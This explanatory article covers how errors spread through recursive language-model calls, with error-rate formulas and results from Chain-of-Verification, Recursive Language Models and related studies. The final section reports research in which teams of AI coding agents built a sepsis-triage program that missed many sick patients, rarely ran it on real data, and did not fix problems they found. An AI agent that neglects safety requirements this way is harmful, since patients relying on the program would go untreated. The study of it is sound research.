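Errors had fewer ways to spread than in a real application because the program divided every question correctly and always received true answers to the simplest ones, such as whether an edge joins two points of a graph. It also used these answers to check the model. To find the distance from x to y, it asked the model for the first point on the shortest path and returned a question mark instead of a number if that point was not next to x. This check did not catch a neighbouring point that led in the wrong direction.

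The experiments included no deliberation or voting, so they did not test Christiano's remedy.

### How good the checks need to be

A simple model gives a threshold for how reliably a parent call must correct the results it receives. Suppose each call makes a fresh error with probability ε and uses the results of b subcalls. Let e be the chance that a subcall's result is wrong, and m the chance that a wrong result gets past the parent and spoils its answer. For small error rates, the parent is then wrong with a probability of about

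e′ = ε + b·m·e

If b·m is below 1, the error rate levels off at ε/(1 − b·m) as the tree gets deeper. If b·m is 1 or more, the rate keeps growing with depth. The table uses ε = 1% and b = 3.

| Levels in the tree | m = 0.2 | m = 1/3 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| No limit | 2.5% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

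A tree with six levels contains 364 calls, and the chance that none of them makes an error is 0.99^364, or 2.6%. Yet with m = 0.2, the final answer is right more than 97% of the time. Each extra level triples the number of calls where an error could start, but an error that starts there has to get past one more parent, and each parent stops four in five of the errors that reach it.

The approximation overestimates the error rate when errors are common, because it counts an answer with two errors twice. If wrong results get past the parent independently, an exact calculation for m = 0.5 gives an error rate that levels off at about 77%, which is still high.

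As in a single run, recovery requires both detecting an error and repairing it. If a parent notices 80% of wrong results but only half of its replacements are right, m is 0.6. With three subcalls per parent, b·m is then 1.8, well above the threshold of 1. With ten subcalls per parent, m would have to be below 0.1 to stay under the threshold.

### Shared weaknesses and false alarms

When the parent and subcall are the same model, their correlated errors raise m, and the average value of m understates the harm these errors cause.

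Suppose that 5% of fresh errors are ones that every copy of the model misses, and that parents correct 80% of the others. The average m for fresh errors is then 0.24, and the formula gives a limit of 3.6%. But the errors that every copy misses pass every check. In the six-level tree, the chance that at least one of the 364 calls makes such an error is about 17%, and it grows with every level. The threshold therefore has to hold for the errors that the checks are least likely to correct. Lowering m for those errors requires something the copies don't share, such as a program, a source document or a separately trained verifier.

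Stricter checks can also raise the error rate. False alarms add about b·f to a parent's error rate, where f is the chance that the parent replaces a right result with a wrong one. Suppose a stricter check lowers m from 0.5 to 0.2 but raises f from zero to 1%. In a two-level tree, the error rate rises from 2.5% to 4.6%. The two checks perform about equally well at four levels, and the stricter one is better only in deeper trees, where its error rate levels off at about 10%.

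Even a recheck that changes nothing can greatly increase the number of calls. If every parent runs each of its subcalls twice, the six-level tree grows from 364 calls to 9,331.

### Answering checking questions without the draft

One way to lower m is to hide an earlier answer from the call that checks it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a single level of subcalls. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft's claims, answers them, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model writes a question about where she was born, answers Chicago, and drops her from the list.

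In the joint version, the model writes the checking questions and their answers in a single response, with the draft in its prompt. In the two-step version, a second prompt contains only the questions. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt. The researchers ran all three on Llama 65B with 56 questions, each asking for people of a given profession born in a given city.

| Method | Share of listed names that were right | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer |
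|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The final lists contained 33% as many wrong names as the drafts when the model could see the draft while checking, and 23% or 27% as many when it couldn't. These percentages only roughly estimate m, since a revision can also add new names. They fit the researchers' explanation that a model tends to repeat false claims in its context. Giving each question its own prompt did not help further on this set.

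The checks also removed about a third of the correct names. Leaving a name off a list may do little harm, but a parent call that lost a third of the correct results from its subcalls could hardly complete a calculation. Checking doesn't always cause such a loss. On 418 general-knowledge questions with several answers each, the share of correct answers the model found rose from 38% to 42% with the joint version of the checks and to 46% with the factored version.

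Hiding the draft can't help when the model has the fact wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm incorrect answers without outside data.

### Recursive Language Models

In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model designs its own tree of calls. The system stores a long input as a variable in an interactive Python session. The root model first receives only basic information, such as the input's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to subcalls. The program stores the results in additional variables.

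At depth zero, the model can write code but not make subcalls. At depth one, subcalls go to an ordinary model. At greater depths, subcalls get their own Python session and can make further subcalls. The table gives scores in percent on four tasks. CodeQA has questions about large collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers require several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to sort nearly every line of a long list into categories and count them. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of users whose lines meet some condition. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its subcalls.

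| Model and depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
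| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 made most of its gain at depth zero, just by keeping the input outside its context. Subcalls mattered more on the two OOLONG tasks, where almost every line affects the answer, so a keyword search works much less well than reading the text.

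Deeper recursion generally helped GPT-5, most clearly on OOLONG-Pairs, though that task has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48% at depth one to 26% at depth two. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weaker results at greater depth to syntax errors, which it makes far more often than GPT-5. Only the root writes code at depth one, but the subcalls also write code at depth two, and each of them can fail in the same way. In the formula, depth then raises ε, the rate of fresh errors, whatever the value of m.

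In one failed run, needless checking led Qwen3-Coder to give a wrong answer to a task it had already finished. The task was to list pairs of users who had asked certain kinds of question. The model used subcalls to classify 787 questions, found 131 matching users and stored the full list of pairs in a variable. Instead of returning the list, it checked it and then repeated the process five times with new subcalls. When the system prompted it for an answer, it ignored the stored list and wrote an answer itself, which was wrong.

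The way a model divides a task also matters. On a set of problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with subcalls, and 65.6% when the prompt also explained how to divide the problems. Without that explanation, subcalls lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26.0% to 5.6%.

### Failures at depth two

The first version of the recursive system used a depth of one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the original tests with other models and also tested a depth of two. One of these tests, S-NIAH, is a simple search for a phrase or number hidden in irrelevant text.

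| Model and task | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink, but the evidence for a difference between depths one and two is weak because each score comes from one run on 20 questions. DeepSeek's drop on S-NIAH amounts to three questions, and the drops on OOLONG to fewer than two. There is clearer evidence that using the system at all hurts performance on an easy search, since both models had found every answer without it. DeepSeek scored 0% on OOLONG because it wrapped its correct answers in long explanations, which the scoring program rejected.

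One S-NIAH question asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text. At depth two, DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it must have recalled from training. Somewhere in the chain of calls, the question had become separated from the text. The root still had the text in a variable and could have searched it, but returned the answer without doing so.

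In another case, at depth one, Kimi K2 computed a correct count but failed at the last step by returning the line of Python that would have printed it.

Other runs kept rechecking their answers. DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on one OOLONG question at depth two, making new calls to verify answers it had already extracted, and then returned a long derivation in the wrong format. On S-NIAH, its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds when the model ran alone to 89 seconds at depth one and 345 seconds at depth two.

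### What a subcall returns

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that, if recursion is deep enough, calls with short contexts can carry out computations whose running time is exponential in the length of those contexts. With a fixed limit on depth, recursion can do no more in principle than a single run that keeps summarising its own work. The proofs assume that calls follow their rules exactly, so they leave open whether real models could recurse that deeply without errors ruining the result.

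The researchers acknowledge that a subcall's mistake can spread and corrupt the final answer, especially in deep trees, but they argue that a single long run has the same weakness and that recursion offers partial protection. When a subcall returns, the system discards its reasoning and passes on only the answer. This keeps mistakes in the reasoning out of other calls' contexts, which should prevent self-conditioning on them. But a wrong answer still gets passed on, without the steps that might have shown the parent call why it was wrong.

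One of their experiments illustrates the gap. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a logical formula. Each call sets one variable and uses a subcall to determine whether the rest can be solved. If the subcall returns Yes, the parent accepts it. If it returns No, the parent tries the opposite value. A wrong No may do no harm, because the other branch can still lead to a solution. But when the formula has no solution, a single false Yes can reach the root because each parent accepts it. For these errors b is 2 and m is 1, far above the threshold. If the subcall also returned the values it had found, a program could check every Yes by reading through the formula once.

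The model was trained only on easy and medium formulas. It answered 98% of easy formulas correctly, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The results don't show how many of the mistakes on hard formulas began as a false Yes.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained small models to reproduce a solver's search through positions in 4 × 4 Go. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the entire search in 38.5% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a model that kept everything in one context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A model with the whole record in context can learn shortcuts, such as copying a value from an earlier subproblem that happened to match the final answer in training. An isolated subcall doesn't have that value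 in its context, so the model has to learn the actual rule.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A parent can correct a subcall's wrong result only if it checks for errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible.

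Teams built less safe programs than single agents did, and using a stronger model did not reliably narrow the gap. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

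A Claude model read the agents' records to find what went wrong. Mythos Preview's teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to attempt a fix once they had discovered this. Each coder tended to work only on its own part. Across all five models, the three behaviours of running the program, discovering the problem and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. They accounted for only 16% on the news task, and the researchers did not control them directly, so they may not be the whole cause. Some missed cases also reflect a choice to save money rather than a mistake.

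Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were prompted to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the finished program, with permission to change any file. With Mythos Preview, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 84 percentage points compared with the ordinary team, while replacing the team with a single agent raised it by 60.
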